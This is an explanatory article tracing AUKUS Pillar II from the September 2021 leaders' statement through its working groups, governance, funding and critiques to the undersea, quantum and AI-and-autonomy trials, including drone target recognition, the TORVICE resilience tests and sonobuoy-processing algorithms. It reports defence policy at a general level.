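# How AUKUS Pillar II began: from the September 2021 announcement to the 2022 working groups

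## The September 2021 announcement and its four technology areas

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders at the time, Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden, announced it by video link on 15 September 2021. It was already the next morning in Canberra, so the Australian copy of their statement, *Joint Leaders Statement on AUKUS* (Morrison, Johnson and Biden, 2021), is dated 16 September.

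The announcement is best known for submarines. The United States and the United Kingdom promised to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered, conventionally armed boats, and the three governments gave themselves 18 months to work out how. In that morning's *Background Press Call on AUKUS* (2021), held by the White House, American officials told reporters that the United States had shared this propulsion technology only with Britain, under an arrangement dating from 1958, and that they regarded the Australian exception as a one-off. The decision also ended Australia's contract with the French company Naval Group for 12 diesel-electric submarines. Nobody had told the French government, which recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra.

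On the same day, the leaders also promised to cooperate on other military technology, beginning with four areas. Officials now call this work Pillar II and the submarines Pillar I, but neither label appears in the announcement. Security & Defence PLUS, a research initiative of universities in the three countries, says the two pillars emerged afterwards, but other writers tend to treat them as part of the original agreement. *AUKUS Pillar 2*, Broinowski's briefing for the Australian Parliament, presents the 2021 agreement as including both. *AUKUS Pillar Two*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a line of the 2021 text as the stated purpose of "Pillar Two". This shorthand is convenient, but it makes the technology work look more planned than the original wording does.

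### The joint statement, paragraph by paragraph

*Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (Biden, Morrison and Johnson, 2021) has six short paragraphs. It opens with the leaders' resolve to deepen diplomatic, security and defence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific. It does not mention China. In the second paragraph, the three governments promise to share more information and technology, and to integrate their defence-related science, industry and supply chains more deeply. This promise is broader than anything that follows it.

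The third paragraph introduces the submarines as "the first initiative under AUKUS". In it, the leaders commit to "a shared ambition" to support Australia in acquiring the boats, launch an 18-month search for "an optimal pathway", and aim to bring them into service at the earliest achievable date. The fourth paragraph addresses the concern that Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, would now handle nuclear material. The leaders pledge strict safeguards and accounting for that material.

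The leaders turn to what became Pillar II only in the fifth paragraph, and they give it two sentences, compared with seven for the submarines. In the first, they say they will "also embark on further trilateral collaboration" to improve joint capabilities and interoperability (their forces' ability to operate together). In the second, they name cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and "additional undersea capabilities" as the subjects of the "initial efforts". In the sixth and final paragraph, they recall 70 years of shared history.

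The governments described the four areas as "initial", which let them add others without renegotiating anything, as they did in April 2022. They described the undersea work as "additional", which distinguished it from the nuclear-powered submarines but did not specify what it included. It could have meant sensors, weapons, uncrewed vehicles or all of these.

The announcement gave less detail on the four areas than on the submarines. The submarines had a customer in the Royal Australian Navy, a deadline for the study and two existing national programmes to draw on. The leaders named no budget, project, date or lead body for the four areas, and they did not explain why they had chosen them.

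The leaders also wrote "artificial intelligence" without elaborating. Officials later widened the area to "artificial intelligence and autonomy", where autonomy means a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human direction. Software that sorts sonar recordings for a human analyst is artificial intelligence, but it raises few of the questions that a self-directing vehicle or weapon does. A reader in September 2021 could not have told which of these the leaders had in mind. An American official briefing the press spoke of "particularly applied AI", which suggests that practical military uses took priority over basic research, but gave no further detail.

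The officials who presented AUKUS gave the technology more prominence than the leaders' text did. In the White House briefing, the first speaker described a "new architecture" of meetings between senior defence and foreign policy officials, then cooperation on cyber, AI, quantum and undersea capabilities, then the merging of industrial bases and supply chains, and only then the submarines. In their *Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Joint Statement on AUKUS* (2021), Morrison and his foreign minister, Marise Payne, warned that the technological edge of Australia and its partners was narrowing, and also listed the four areas before the submarines.

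The practical arrangements, however, focused on submarines. Morrison and Payne opened their release with the pursuit of nuclear-powered submarines, said there would be at least eight, and set up a Nuclear-Powered Submarine Taskforce in the Department of Defence. They announced no equivalent for cyber, AI or quantum. Reporters on the American call asked about submarines, China, Britain's role and whether other countries might join, but not about the technology areas.

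### How the technology areas got in

Accounts of the negotiations begin with submarines. Johnson and Morrison, both by then out of office, discussed the origins of AUKUS in *Partnership of Freedom* (2023), a panel that the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, broadcast on 31 May. Johnson said that naval necessity had driven AUKUS, and that Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who headed the Royal Navy in 2021, and the Australian Navy had brought the idea to the politicians. Morrison dated the beginning to early 2020, when he told his defence department to sound out Australia's partners quietly, and said that AUKUS "was initially about submarines".

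Other Australian accounts agree. According to the Geraldton Guardian's *Officials grilled over ‘secret’ nuclear submarine deal*, Senator Simon Birmingham, the Morrison government's leader in the Senate, told a parliamentary hearing that a high-level discussion of submarine capability in March 2020 came before a specific question about nuclear propulsion in May. The journalist Peter Hartcher reconstructed the diplomacy for the *Sydney Morning Herald* in May 2022. A passage reprinted in CFISS's *AUKUS fallout* describes Morrison "confidentially exploring the prospect of nuclear-propelled submarines" with the two allies while Australian officials carried on with the French contract.

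Sources disagree about when the two navies first talked. The defence analyst Julian Lindley-French dates the meeting between Radakin and his Australian counterpart, Vice-Admiral Michael Noonan, to March 2020 in *Operation Hookless* (2021), a blog post published two weeks after the announcement and named after the British codename for the talks. *AUKUS the ScoMo BoJo show* (2022), from the Australian news site Crikey, dates it to March 2021. If Crikey is right, the British had at most six months to help turn a request for submarines into a wider technology partnership. Birmingham's dates do not settle the matter, because Canberra could have studied the question for a year before its admiral raised it in London.

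Either way, very few people took part. Crikey's *AUKUS submarine deal none of your business* (2022) counts about ten insiders in London and, assuming similar numbers elsewhere, estimates about 30 across the three countries. A group that small could agree that quantum technology matters, but it probably could not have consulted the government laboratories and companies that would have to do the work, which may be one reason the statement contains no projects.

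The leaders met in June 2021 at Carbis Bay in Cornwall, where Johnson was hosting the G7 summit. In his memoir, which the journalist Anthony Klan quotes, Johnson writes that his most important job there was to arrange a three-way meeting without the French finding out. He says the "big question" was whether Biden would anger France over a submarine project. Morrison told the Hudson Institute audience that AUKUS was then "about 80 to 90% of the way there" and that Biden still had matters to resolve. The four areas may already have been under discussion in Cornwall, or the drafters may have added them during the summer.

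Johnson's remarks on the technology are the usual evidence for calling it an afterthought, but they are ambiguous. He saw huge potential "if we add on these other things, which we were going to do", and named AI, quantum and cyber. "Add on" implies that these were secondary to the submarines, though "which we were going to do" implies that they were already part of the plan. He was also speaking off the cuff, about 20 months after the announcement.

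Morrison said his government had been "under no illusions" when it took the decision and knew that Pillar II in particular would push up defence spending, in his view to 2.5% of GDP. If ministers foresaw a cost on that scale in 2021, they did not mention it in the announcement. Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, told the same panel that the agreement went far beyond "a couple of submarines". He had left office in January 2021, so he is not a first-hand source on what happened at Carbis Bay or on the drafting that followed.

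One early account, by Lindley-French, connects the widening with Johnson. Lindley-French wrote that Johnson backed the Australian request because he "wanted a much deeper strategic relationship to emerge from it", and counted collaboration on AI, machine learning, quantum computing and cyber warfare as one of the three main elements of the result. This fits the American officials' description of AUKUS as a way to tie Britain more closely to the Indo-Pacific. But Lindley-French gives no source for Johnson's motive and does not claim that Johnson picked the technology areas.

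Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the best-placed witness, told British MPs on 19 November 2025 that the capabilities the leaders had mentioned in 2021 were "relatively immature ideas at the time" (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He was the top civil servant at the British Ministry of Defence until 2021 and national security adviser from March 2021 to September 2022, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *AUKUS in focus* (2025). According to Lindley-French, he also took charge of the Australian request in London.

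He went on to say that trilateral work in new areas of warfare was "an extremely important part of AUKUS", but that the governments still had to identify the best subjects for it. So although his earlier remark alone sounds like an admission that the areas were padding, he was describing a real intention with very little detail behind it. He was equally frank about the submarines, saying that one of Johnson's reasons for pushing AUKUS through was that a second industrial base in Australia would make British submarine building more resilient.

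Lovegrove misremembered the 2021 list as "things like hypersonics, AI, quantum, cyber and so on". The leaders' statement does not mention hypersonics, meaning manoeuvrable weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, and the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS status update* traces that priority to April 2022. Morrison made the same mistake at the Hudson Institute. Both men were at the centre of the negotiations, and both have merged the first list with the later one. This is a natural mistake, but it makes their recollections weak evidence about what anyone intended for a particular area in September 2021.

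"Afterthought" describes fairly well the order in which the submarine and technology work arose. Australia wanted submarines, and James Rogers of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, still gives that as the Australian motive in the Australian Naval Institute's *AUKUS*, written after the three defence ministers met in May 2026. The word also fits the level of preparation, given the missing budget and projects and Lovegrove's verdict on the ideas. The suspicion persisted at the 2025 hearing, where the committee's chair, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, told Lovegrove that he hoped nobody was treating Pillar II as an afterthought.

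The rival reading, that technology was a purpose of AUKUS from the start, rests mostly on the announcement's text and how people received it. A contributor to the IET, the engineering institution, argued soon after the announcement that AUKUS had made AI and quantum computing first-order national security issues. The same piece quotes Tom Tugendhat, then chair of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, who expected shared innovation costs to be "game-changing" for the two smaller countries. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, traces AUKUS to a common fear of China's military build-up and technological advance, and calls the second pillar "equally important". These are outsiders' interpretations and cannot show what the negotiators wanted.

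The second paragraph of the leaders' statement is better evidence. In it they promise to integrate science, industry and supply chains before they mention submarines, which they then present as the first product of that promise. They may have framed it this way because a broad technology partnership is easier to defend than a submarine deal taken from an ally. No participant has said so, and the leaders could have had that motive and still wanted the wider partnership. Most likely, AUKUS began as a submarine request, and the leaders had decided by September 2021 to widen it, well before they knew how to pursue the wider aim.

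In their public accounts, Johnson, Morrison and Lovegrove do not say who proposed the four areas, when the list entered the draft, or whether anyone suggested a fifth area that was rejected. The American officials who briefed the press in 2021 mentioned only several months of "very high-level engagements".

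## From four areas to eight working groups

The leaders' statement of September 2021 named four technology areas but no one to work on them. That month, the three governments set up two Joint Steering Groups of officials from all three countries, one for submarines and one for "advanced capabilities", as they then called the technology work. The UK Government's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings*, dated 17 December 2021, covers the groups' first meetings, both at the Pentagon. The advanced capabilities group met on 9 December and the submarine group on 14 December.

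By then the submarine officials had working groups, a signed agreement on exchanging naval nuclear propulsion information and an 18-month timetable. The readout mentions nothing comparable for advanced capabilities. The officials responsible for those promised to settle a programme of work by early 2022. They also agreed to look for opportunities outside the four areas the leaders had given them, though the readout does not name any. They were therefore already considering new areas at their first meeting, before they had decided what to do in the original four.

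The steering groups met several more times that winter and spring, with sessions in Canberra, London and Washington. On 10 March 2022 the three national security advisers, Lovegrove among them, met online as the Senior Officials Group, reviewed the work and gave direction. The longer list became public less than four weeks later, so they may have approved it that day, but the governments did not say so.

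The list appeared in a White House fact sheet on 5 April 2022, the day Morrison, Johnson and Biden reviewed progress. AUKUS now had 17 working groups across "two related lines of effort", nine for submarines and eight for advanced capabilities. Each group had already met more than once. The governments reported "strong progress" in the original four areas and said they had recently begun work in four more: hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing.

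The fact sheet does not match groups to areas, but there are as many groups as areas. Nicastro's (2024) briefing for the US Congress, *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, lists one group for each area. He calls six of the groups technological and two, innovation and information sharing, functional. The functional groups deal with how the three countries work together, whatever the technology.

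### What each level decides

The fact sheet describes three levels of officials below the leaders, though not their exact powers. The Senior Officials Group reviews the whole partnership and sets its direction. The Joint Steering Groups turn that direction into a programme, and the working groups do the detailed work on each subject.

The clearest public example of this process comes from the submarine side. In February 2022, joint teams from the three countries spent several weeks visiting Australian sites to assess the country's nuclear expertise, infrastructure and workforce. The submarine steering group considered their findings on 28 February and planned to use them in choosing how Australia would acquire its boats.

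For advanced capabilities, the best evidence is the steering group's meeting of 28–29 July 2022. According to the White House's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings* (2022), officials decided to speed up near-term work on hypersonics, counter-hypersonics and cyber, and recommitted themselves to information sharing and the other working groups. The steering group could therefore prioritize two of the eight areas, but the choice was a mild one, since it closed none of the others and no extra money was announced.

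By the first anniversary of AUKUS, Anthony Albanese had replaced Morrison and Liz Truss had replaced Johnson. The new leaders kept the programme. Their statement with Biden of 23 September 2022 listed six "advanced capability initiatives", starting with hypersonics and electronic warfare, both added in April (White House, 2022). It mentioned information sharing and innovation only in the next sentence, as ways to support the six.

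| Area | September 2021, repeated in December | 5 April 2022 | July 2022 | 23 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea | "additional undersea capabilities" | "undersea capabilities" | not named | "additional undersea capabilities" |
| Quantum | "quantum technologies" | "quantum technologies" | not named | "quantum technologies" |
| AI | "artificial intelligence" | "artificial intelligence and autonomy" | not named | "artificial intelligence and autonomy" |
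| Cyber | "cyber capabilities" | "advanced cyber" | "cyber" | "cyber" |
| Hypersonics | absent | "hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities" | "hypersonics and counter-hypersonics" | "hypersonics and counter-hypersonics" |
| Electronic warfare | absent | "electronic warfare" | not named | "electronic warfare capabilities" |
| Innovation | absent | "innovation" | not named | a means of support |
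| Information sharing | absent | "information sharing" | "information-sharing" | a means of support |

The governments chose the areas and set up the working groups without using the word "pillar", which appears in none of these documents. The label seems to have become official in 2023. In a ministerial answer from the middle of that year, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the British government reported "productive discussions on Pillar 2 progress" among senior AUKUS officials in London. An earlier speech or briefing may contain the term.

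The same answer mentions the Advanced Capabilities Executive Group, which does not appear in the 2022 documents. Air Marshal Tim Jones, who sits on it for Britain, told the UK Parliament's Defence Committee on 2 December 2025 that the project workstreams and their working groups come under it. It may be the steering group under a new name. However, *Hegseth Hosts AUKUS Meeting With Australia, U.K. Counterparts*, a U.S. Air Force account of a later ministerial meeting, still refers to joint steering groups, so both may exist.

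### Who led the work in each country

No single person or office ran the technology work for all three governments. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and several parts of the Pentagon all took part in AUKUS, according to Nicastro. Congress later tried to assign responsibility more firmly. Its defence act for fiscal year 2024 told the Pentagon to designate a senior civilian official for AUKUS and the State Department to appoint a senior adviser.

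The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments, at first led Britain's work on AUKUS. The senior official responsible later moved back to the Ministry of Defence. A summary of evidence to MPs on the parliamentary website Beyond the Vote (2025) links this move to weaker coordination across government. By 2023 the Defence Secretary was the responsible minister, and his department's top civil servant was the most senior official.

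Australia runs Pillar II from a division of its Department of Defence that also handles defence trade and regulation. The division's head, David Nockels, described the programme to companies in the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). The submarines have their own agency, where the United States Studies Centre counted more than 550 employees in 2025. The centre also found that the British defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team and that the Pentagon's AUKUS senior adviser post was vacant.

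Staff turnover is especially damaging in an arrangement like this one, because so much depends on officials knowing their counterparts, and those relationships take time to rebuild when a whole team leaves. Jones told MPs that the Royal Navy's lead on undersea work met his counterparts in person three or four times a year and spoke to them by video every six to eight weeks. Jones thought this partly explained why the undersea work had gone well.

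### What the structure lacked

Pillar II has no treaty of its own, whereas the submarine work had the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement, which came into force on 8 February 2022. For advanced capabilities, the April fact sheet mentions only an "arrangement" on quantum technology. Officials could therefore add areas quickly, but no Pillar II treaty obliged any government to pay for them.

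Pillar II also has no common budget. The United States has set aside some money of its own. Nicastro records a Pentagon request for $25 million for "AUKUS Innovation Initiatives" in fiscal year 2024, of which Congress granted half, and a further $14.7 million for AUKUS and coalition warfare. The Pentagon asked for about $79.8 million for 2025. These sums are small for eight areas that include hypersonic weapons, although ordinary defence programmes may also pay for AUKUS work. Australia's ten-year defence investment programme does not specify how much will go to Pillar II, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*.

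Nockels defends this arrangement as deliberate. He argues that too many innovation programmes have struggled because they operated in isolation, whereas a project inside the regular defence budget has an owner who wants the result and can put it into service. This is a reasonable argument, since armed forces often neglect inventions they did not ask for. But national funding also leaves each country free to pay only for what it already wanted. The United States Studies Centre adds that the partners took three years to settle on this approach, while companies and universities were expecting new money.

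The three countries also have no joint buying authority. Even in the undersea project that ministers announced in May 2026, each country is to develop equipment through its own system and then offer it to the others for purchase. The countries can test a device together, but each decides separately whether to buy it.

The governments also published few targets. In April 2022 they gave timetables for undersea and quantum trials, but none for the other six areas and no date for putting anything into service. More than three years later, Jones told MPs that all the partners saw room for "more firm deliverables" and for setting and measuring targets properly.

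### The offer to other allies

In April 2022 the governments also said they would seek to involve "allies and close partners" as the work matured. They repeated the offer, which applied only to the technology work, in July and September without naming a country or setting conditions for entry.

The AUKUS governments took two years to name a candidate, saying in April 2024 that they were considering cooperation with Japan on Pillar II projects. South Korea, Canada and New Zealand were soon discussing possible roles too. According to Nicastro, supporters expected new partners to add technology, industry and political weight against China. Opponents feared leaks of sensitive American technology, or thought a larger group would provoke Beijing.

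A more practical objection is that three countries were already finding it hard to agree, which is why the United States Studies Centre called the invitations premature. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee recommended pausing expansion until the original partners could show tangible progress, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of its findings, *8th Report* (2026). Japan has nevertheless taken part in some work. Nockels described a joint effort to send underwater vehicles new tasks by acoustic signal so that they don't have to surface.

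### Technologies before problems

The most basic criticism of Pillar II is that its founders started with a list of technologies instead of a military problem the three countries shared. In *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* (2025), the United States Studies Centre calls the programme "a solution in search of a problem". The Centre argues that the original four areas were already vague and that eight made "an immense agenda". Without a common problem, officials had no agreed way to rank the areas.

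The April 2022 fact sheet largely supports this. It comes closest to describing a military problem under electronic warfare, where it refers to helping forces operate in "contested and degraded environments". But it does not describe a specific task, such as tracking submarines through a particular strait, for which one could compare the value of a quantum sensor and an underwater drone. Nicastro observes that official American statements on AUKUS have generally avoided naming particular threats. A shared military problem in the Indo-Pacific would be hard to describe publicly without mentioning China, but the governments could list technologies without doing so.

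The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, published the most detailed alternative, Bryce Barros's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, on 3 December 2026. Barros proposes that the partners first agree on an operational problem, then check whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on the remaining gaps. He would judge the programme by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first use, not just by the number of demonstrations.

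Barros would work through existing AUKUS and national institutions. The United States Studies Centre would go further, with a shared fund, stronger political oversight and a focus on one to three leading projects. Neither proposal removes the underlying difficulty that the three countries have different priorities. Starting from a problem would expose that disagreement before they spent money on trials, but they would still have to settle it.

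The lack of direction has also affected industry. The UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* quotes a complaint that nobody is telling companies exactly what to deliver and that they are "spending money on assumptions". Luke Pollard, the British defence industry minister, accepted the point in principle and confirmed that the government would narrow Pillar II to a few "signature" projects.

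The governments' main reply is that outsiders cannot see most of the work. Nockels said in 2026 that the charge of no progress in five years "could not be further from the truth" and that much of the work was classified. He then listed unclassified activities from the previous year or so, including hypersonic flight tests, trials of quantum clocks and an exercise off eastern Australia with about 30 industry products. The trials have continued, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported another in October.

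This reply refutes the claim that Pillar II has produced nothing. Secrecy also makes outside judgments about delivery less certain, and the United States Studies Centre concedes that serious work may be going on "behind closed doors". But Nockels's list consists mainly of tests and demonstrations, which Barros considers an insufficient measure. Secrecy does not explain why the founders chose these eight areas or how officials were supposed to rank them.

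Ministers and senior officials have conceded much of the criticism of Pillar II's design. Lovegrove told the House of Commons Defence Committee in November 2025 that he had found too many ideas in Pillar II for his comfort. John Healey, then the British Defence Secretary, went further on 30 May 2026, saying, "For too long in Aukus, we talked too much and delivered too little," according to GB News' *Britain, US and Australia to develop underwater drones as part of Aukus*. Nockels gave his much more positive account only a few weeks later.

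### Do the eight groups still exist?

All eight working groups were active in May 2024, when Nicastro wrote that there were "at least eight". The "at least" was reasonable because the governments had announced in April that they would also explore long-range fires (weapons that strike distant targets) but had not added them to the public list.

By the end of 2025 the list of eight had shrunk, and Jones spoke of "the six areas of pillar 2", each with project workstreams and working groups. As of 2026, the Australian Department of Defence lists the same six technologies that the leaders named in September 2022: quantum, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonics. Innovation and information sharing are no longer on the list, although officials still run innovation competitions and work to ease technology exchange. The governments may have closed those two groups,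 merged them into other bodies or stopped counting them as areas.

The partners may now intend to pursue fewer than six seriously. Lovegrove said in November 2025 that they had narrowed the programme to about four proposed areas, which he could not name because he believed they were classified. Australia had agreed to the proposals, and American officials were still considering them.

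## The original areas: undersea systems, quantum, AI and cyber

The three governments' April 2022 fact sheet named a project in only two of the original four areas. AURAS covered underwater robots, and AQuA was an arrangement for coordinating quantum research. For AI and cyber, the fact sheet gave only aims. But the first public trial, a year later, was of AI, and in August 2023 the United States Studies Centre could find no published results from either AURAS or AQuA.

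### Undersea systems

Uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) range from torpedo-shaped devices that two people can lift to vessels the length of a bus. Navies want them because crewed submarines are scarce and expensive. A UUV can monitor a seabed cable or search a minefield without putting a crew at risk, and Nicastro also lists intelligence gathering and attacks on submarines and ships as possible uses. The main difficulty is communication, because most radio signals fade within a few metres in seawater and sound carries little data. Nobody can steer a UUV from shore as a pilot steers a drone, so it has to do much of its work autonomously.

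Under the AUKUS Undersea Robotics Autonomous Systems (AURAS) project, the governments promised to collaborate on autonomous underwater vehicles, with the first trials in 2023, but did not say what they would build or buy. They appear to have kept to that date, as the Pentagon announced a joint exercise in November 2023 in protecting underwater infrastructure with autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The defence ministers did not use the project's name in their joint statements of December 2023, September 2024 and May 2026.

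By then the partners had moved on to more specific work, fitting existing submarines to launch and recover UUVs through their torpedo tubes, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023). The UUVs could then go into waters too shallow or dangerous for the submarines. The ministers also announced a series of exercises, now called Maritime Big Play, in which the three countries operate uncrewed vessels together and share the data. In *AUKUS statement* (2024), they said the first large demonstration would involve about 30 systems.

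On 30 May 2026 the ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project". The *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) explains that the three countries will develop payloads (the sensors, weapons and other equipment a vehicle carries) for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and systems that let the vehicles share information and work together. They will not build a common vehicle. Each country will first develop a different kind of payload that the others can fit to their own vehicles. The three will then design and produce further payloads jointly. Deliveries are due to start in 2027.

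This division of labour is sensible because all three countries already had their own UUV programmes, and a common vehicle would have threatened at least some of them. The idea was not new, though. The United States Studies Centre found that the Pentagon had requested $10 million in the fiscal year 2024 budget for UUV payloads for three-country missions.

On 13 September 2026, Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed underwater vehicle, launched an American Mk 48 torpedo off Scotland. It was the first time either country had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The torpedo was inert, and the test was meant to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections between weapon and vehicle. It therefore provides little evidence of whether Excalibur could find a target on its own.

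Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, treats the launch as one of several milestones. He notes that the US Navy had approved the project behind it in February, three months before ministers announced the signature project. He also describes Exercise Lanternfish, in which the three navies spent six weeks linking various autonomous vehicles into a single network to monitor seabed infrastructure.

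In October the partners held Maritime Big Play Pacific off San Diego. Australia used it to reveal payloads for its Ghost Shark and Speartooth UUVs and its Bluebottle surface vessel. The payloads include sea mines, supply caches and small uncrewed aircraft, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026).

Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, and its navy is already receiving the first of them. Rafidiarimanda partly credits the AUKUS trials for the purchase. If he is right, Ghost Shark comes closer than anything else in the undersea area to meeting ASPI's demand that experiments inform decisions about what to buy and put into service. But Australia developed the vehicle with the American company Anduril, outside any three-country programme, and might well have bought it anyway.

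### Quantum technologies

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of individual atoms and particles of light. They have possible military applications in communications, computing and sensing. Under the AUKUS Quantum Arrangement (AQuA), the governments promised to speed up investment in "generation-after-next" equipment, starting with positioning, navigation and timing. They also promised to include quantum technologies in trials over the next three years, until about April 2025.

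Navigation was a natural place to start, because armed forces depend heavily on GPS and an enemy can interfere with it. The satellites' signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a cheap jammer can drown them out. The signals also don't penetrate seawater, so a submarine must come near the surface and raise an antenna to receive them, which risks revealing its position.

Between satellite fixes, submarines and aircraft use inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer works out the vehicle's position from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate. In the simplest case, a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, would put the position off by 180 metres after ten minutes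 and 720 metres after twenty. Real systems correct part of this error, but they still drift over hours and days.

A quantum accelerometer measures the motion of a cloud of very cold atoms. Laser pulses split each atom's wave along two paths and then recombine it, producing an interference pattern. The pattern shifts in proportion to the acceleration and to the square of the time between pulses. Atoms of the same kind are identical and do not wear out, so the sensor should drift less than a mechanical one. A submarine could stay deep for longer between position fixes, and an aircraft could hold its course when satellite navigation is jammed.

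Quantum clocks keep precise time for navigation and communications when the satellite signal disappears. Other quantum sensors detect slight variations in gravity or magnetism, which a vessel can compare with a map to find its position without sending or receiving a signal. Engineers have to make these delicate laboratory instruments work on something that moves and vibrates.

The AUKUS governments have published few results on quantum. In December 2023 the defence ministers said they were "accelerating the development" of quantum navigation, which would also support the future AUKUS submarines. Biden, Albanese and Starmer (2024), in *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia*, claimed "further strides" in quantum technologies without naming any. Nine days later, the defence ministers issued a much longer account of Pillar II that did not mention quantum.

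The partners carried out some quantum trials, but it is unclear from public evidence whether they kept to their timetable. The quantum clock tests that Nockels listed in 2026 took place roughly a year earlier, probably after the three-year period had ended. Officials may have classified any earlier trials.

### Artificial intelligence and autonomy

By April 2022, the governments had changed "artificial intelligence" to "artificial intelligence and autonomy". They did not explain the change, but it added robots and drones, and the question of what they may do without a person's approval. AI was already a broad subject. American law, which Nicastro quotes, defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set.

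The two broad aims in the fact sheet were to make military decisions faster and more precise and to defend against "AI-enabled threats". Early work would focus on adopting AI sooner and making it more resilient in "contested environments", where an enemy may jam radio links or fake satellite signals. The published accounts of the 2023 and 2024 trials cover speed, precision and resilience but do not describe a test against an opponent's AI.

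The first three-country trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon, on Salisbury Plain in southern England. More than 70 people took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). They used British and Australian drones to find and track military vehicles on the ground, including a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an old Eastern Bloc troop carrier.

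Teams from the three countries first trained and tested shared machine-learning models for recognising targets, then loaded them onto different countries' drones, which searched together as a "collaborative swarm". When new targets appeared, the teams retrained the models in flight and shared the updated versions. Engineers usually collect a drone's recordings after it lands and install an improved model later, which gives an enemy time to benefit from a new vehicle or a change of camouflage. Exchanging models is also difficult because a model that works with one drone's camera and computer may fail with another's.

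The ministry called the retraining and the exchange of models world firsts. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the same achievements and said the partners were learning how to field "robust and trustworthy AI". The trial showed that the three countries' systems could work together, but neither ministry published a detection rate or a count of false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how well the systems identified targets.

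A second trial, TORVICE, tested resilience more directly. Janes (2024) reported that it ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain sent two Viking robotic vehicles, and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with self-driving equipment its army had developed. While the vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route, Australian scientists attacked them with electronic jamming, lasers and navigation interference. Some of the vehicles stood in for mobile missile launchers, but none carried weapons, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The governments did not publish how many missions failed or which attacks did the most damage.

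By the end of 2023, the partners had grouped this work under the name Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies, or RAAIT. They took it to Project Convergence, a large American-led military experiment, in early 2024. Drones from all three countries shared airspace and looked for targets, while a joint team on the ground retrained the drones' AI. The British account, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (2024), describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" ground targets. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the strikes were simulated.

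According to the same Australian account, Kimberly Sablon, a senior Pentagon official for AI, said the partners were no longer training their systems only on American operational data. Access to more varied data is one of the better arguments for doing this work jointly. Models often perform poorly in conditions missing from their training data, so recordings from other countries' equipment and terrain should make them more reliable.

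Getting the technology into service has taken longer than planned. In December 2023 the ministers aimed to integrate RAAIT into national programmes during 2024. In September 2024 they welcomed plans "to explore" introducing the targeting technology into operational units "in the coming years".

The AI work has gone further in hunting submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that drops floating listening devices called sonobuoys, which transmit underwater sound to the aircraft. The crew must pick out a submarine from the noise of ships, waves and marine life, often with many buoys transmitting at once. The partners developed common algorithms to process data from each country's buoys. In December 2023 the ministers said they had demonstrated the algorithms and would deploy them, and by September 2024 they said they had deployed them.

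This is the clearest case of AUKUS AI leaving the trial stage. It is also one of the less controversial uses, since the software helps an operator interpret sound and does not attack anything. The ministers have not said how many aircraft use it or how much it improves detection. They planned to expand its use in 2025 but did not report in their May 2026 statement whether they had.

The AI demonstrated in late 2026 was mostly for underwater vehicles. At the Maritime Big Play in October, the British company DAS showed software that lets a group of uncrewed underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a central commander. DAS says this makes the vehicles more reliable when communications fail, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). SEA, also British, demonstrated a tool that predicts how well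 acoustic messages will travel through a given stretch of water. Both address the communication problem that makes autonomy necessary underwater.

Britain and the United States have begun a separate AI and autonomy partnership, which Naval Today reported alongside the torpedo test. It aims to protect critical infrastructure and detect threats, subjects that overlap heavily with Pillar II, but Australia is not part of it. The two governments may find it quicker to work as a pair, but if they put their best people and data into the new partnership, that could weaken the three-country group.

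### Safety and human control of AI

The founding documents contain nothing specific about AI safety. In September 2021 the leaders pledged strict safeguards for nuclear material, and in April 2022 their governments repeated that they would meet the highest non-proliferation standards. They made no similar commitment to test AI, limit its use or keep a person in control of weapons. National rules still applied, including a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but the three governments did not publish a common standard when they set up the working group.

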